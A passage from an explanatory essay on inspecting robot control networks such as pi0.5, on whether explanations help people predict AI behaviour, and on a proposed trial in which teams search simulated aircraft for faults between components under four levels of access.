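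Without the copied activity, however, the same arm went to the object's new position. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what the copied activity represents but weaker evidence that the same mechanism causes the failures in ordinary tests. Suning Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure on real robots and blamed changes in the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues think the fault lies later, in the part that produces movements. Engineers would repair different parts of the network depending on who is right.

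Inspection also distinguished between two explanations for a failure that look the same from outside. When researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. The model might not have encoded the instruction, or it might have encoded it without this changing the robot's actions. A simple program identified the type of instruction from the model's late internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. The model had therefore encoded this information, but it had little effect on what the robot did when the scene already made the task obvious.

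The researchers acknowledge that they compared models only in simulation and tested just one model on the real arm, using one pair of tasks. They cannot tell whether the activity represents fixed positions in the room or positions relative to other objects. In one layer, less than 1% of the copied activity fell within the normal range, although the random activity was at least as unusual and did not redirect the robot. The study needed more than 420,000 episodes and about 10,000 hours on powerful processors.

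A tester who checks only how closely a simplified picture of a network matches the original activity can end up trusting one that has lost essential information. A second network, trained to summarise π0.5's internal activity, captured more than 95% of the variation. But when the robot had to run on the summary, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the summary had averaged away the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

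Other researchers report similar difficulties. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that methods from language models do not transfer cleanly to robots, because movements are harder to interpret than words and every check requires an expensive run of the robot. As late as October 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* described itself as the first systematic study of the internal computation these models use to process altered instructions. All of these studies concern robots that handle objects. A car or an aircraft moves through surroundings that change much more, so the same methods may find less there, or their findings may cost more to check.

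### Whether explanations help people predict

Inspection has to produce something people can use. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's explainable-AI programme paid for studies of whether explanations improved people's understanding of a system. In one, Andrew Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University showed 124 people without AI training a program that played a simple strategy game. Some saw a map of which parts of the game influenced the program's choices, some saw bars showing the rewards it predicted for each option, some saw both, and some neither.

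Only the people who saw both explanations understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither. They also found the task much more demanding, and in some situations they were worse than every other group at predicting the program's next move. Someone who can better explain how a system works can therefore still be worse at predicting what it will do next, which is what Wood thinks soldiers need to know.

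Experience with the system may help more than explanations. In a 2018 study, Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict how a program would answer questions about pictures, and when it would be wrong. Explanations did not improve their predictions, but seeing the program's real answer after each guess did. This lends some support to Wood's comparison with dog handlers. It is weaker evidence about testers, because they can check an explanation by experiment.

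### A hunt for faults between components

A better trial would use a system with several components and faults that arise only when the components are joined. A laboratory could build 20 simulated versions of the search aircraft, 16 with one such fault each and 4 with none. In one version, a new detector could give half-hidden cars scores just below the tracker's threshold. In another, the tracker could discard a vehicle's earlier positions whenever its label changed, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Every component would first have to pass its own tests.

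The laboratory should create some of the faults through ordinary training, for example by leaving dry ground out of the detector's photographs. Faults that someone inserts afterwards may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Twelve teams would then look for the faults with four levels of access:

| Level of access | What the team can use |
|---|---|
| Flights | Any simulated flights it chooses, observed from outside |
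| Interfaces | The same flights, with recordings of everything that passes between components |
| Internals | All of the above, with each component's code, parameters and training data |
| Suppliers | All of the above, with a day of questions to each company's engineers |

Each team would examine five aircraft at each of the four levels of access and spend two days on each aircraft. Four of the five would have a fault and one would not. Three teams would examine each aircraft at each level, and the order would vary, so differences in the teams' skill and in the difficulty of the faults would affect all four levels about equally. This gives 48 attempts to find a fault at each level, usually enough to tell a success rate of 25% from one of 50%.

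To succeed, a team would have to describe the fault and use that description to predict the results of ten new flights. The laboratory would also count false alarms on sound aircraft, since a method that flags every aircraft is useless to a buyer.

Suppose the teams found 25% of the faults from flights alone, 50% with recordings from the interfaces and 52% with the components' internals as well. A buyer should then insist on recorders and put less effort into negotiating for parameters. If the figures were 25%, 30% and 60%, access to the internals would be worth negotiating hard for, even at a higher price. The laboratory should also look closely at any faults that all 12 teams missed. For those faults, a buyer would need a runtime limit that works even when nobody knows the fault exists. If engineers could not build one, the aircraft should not fly.
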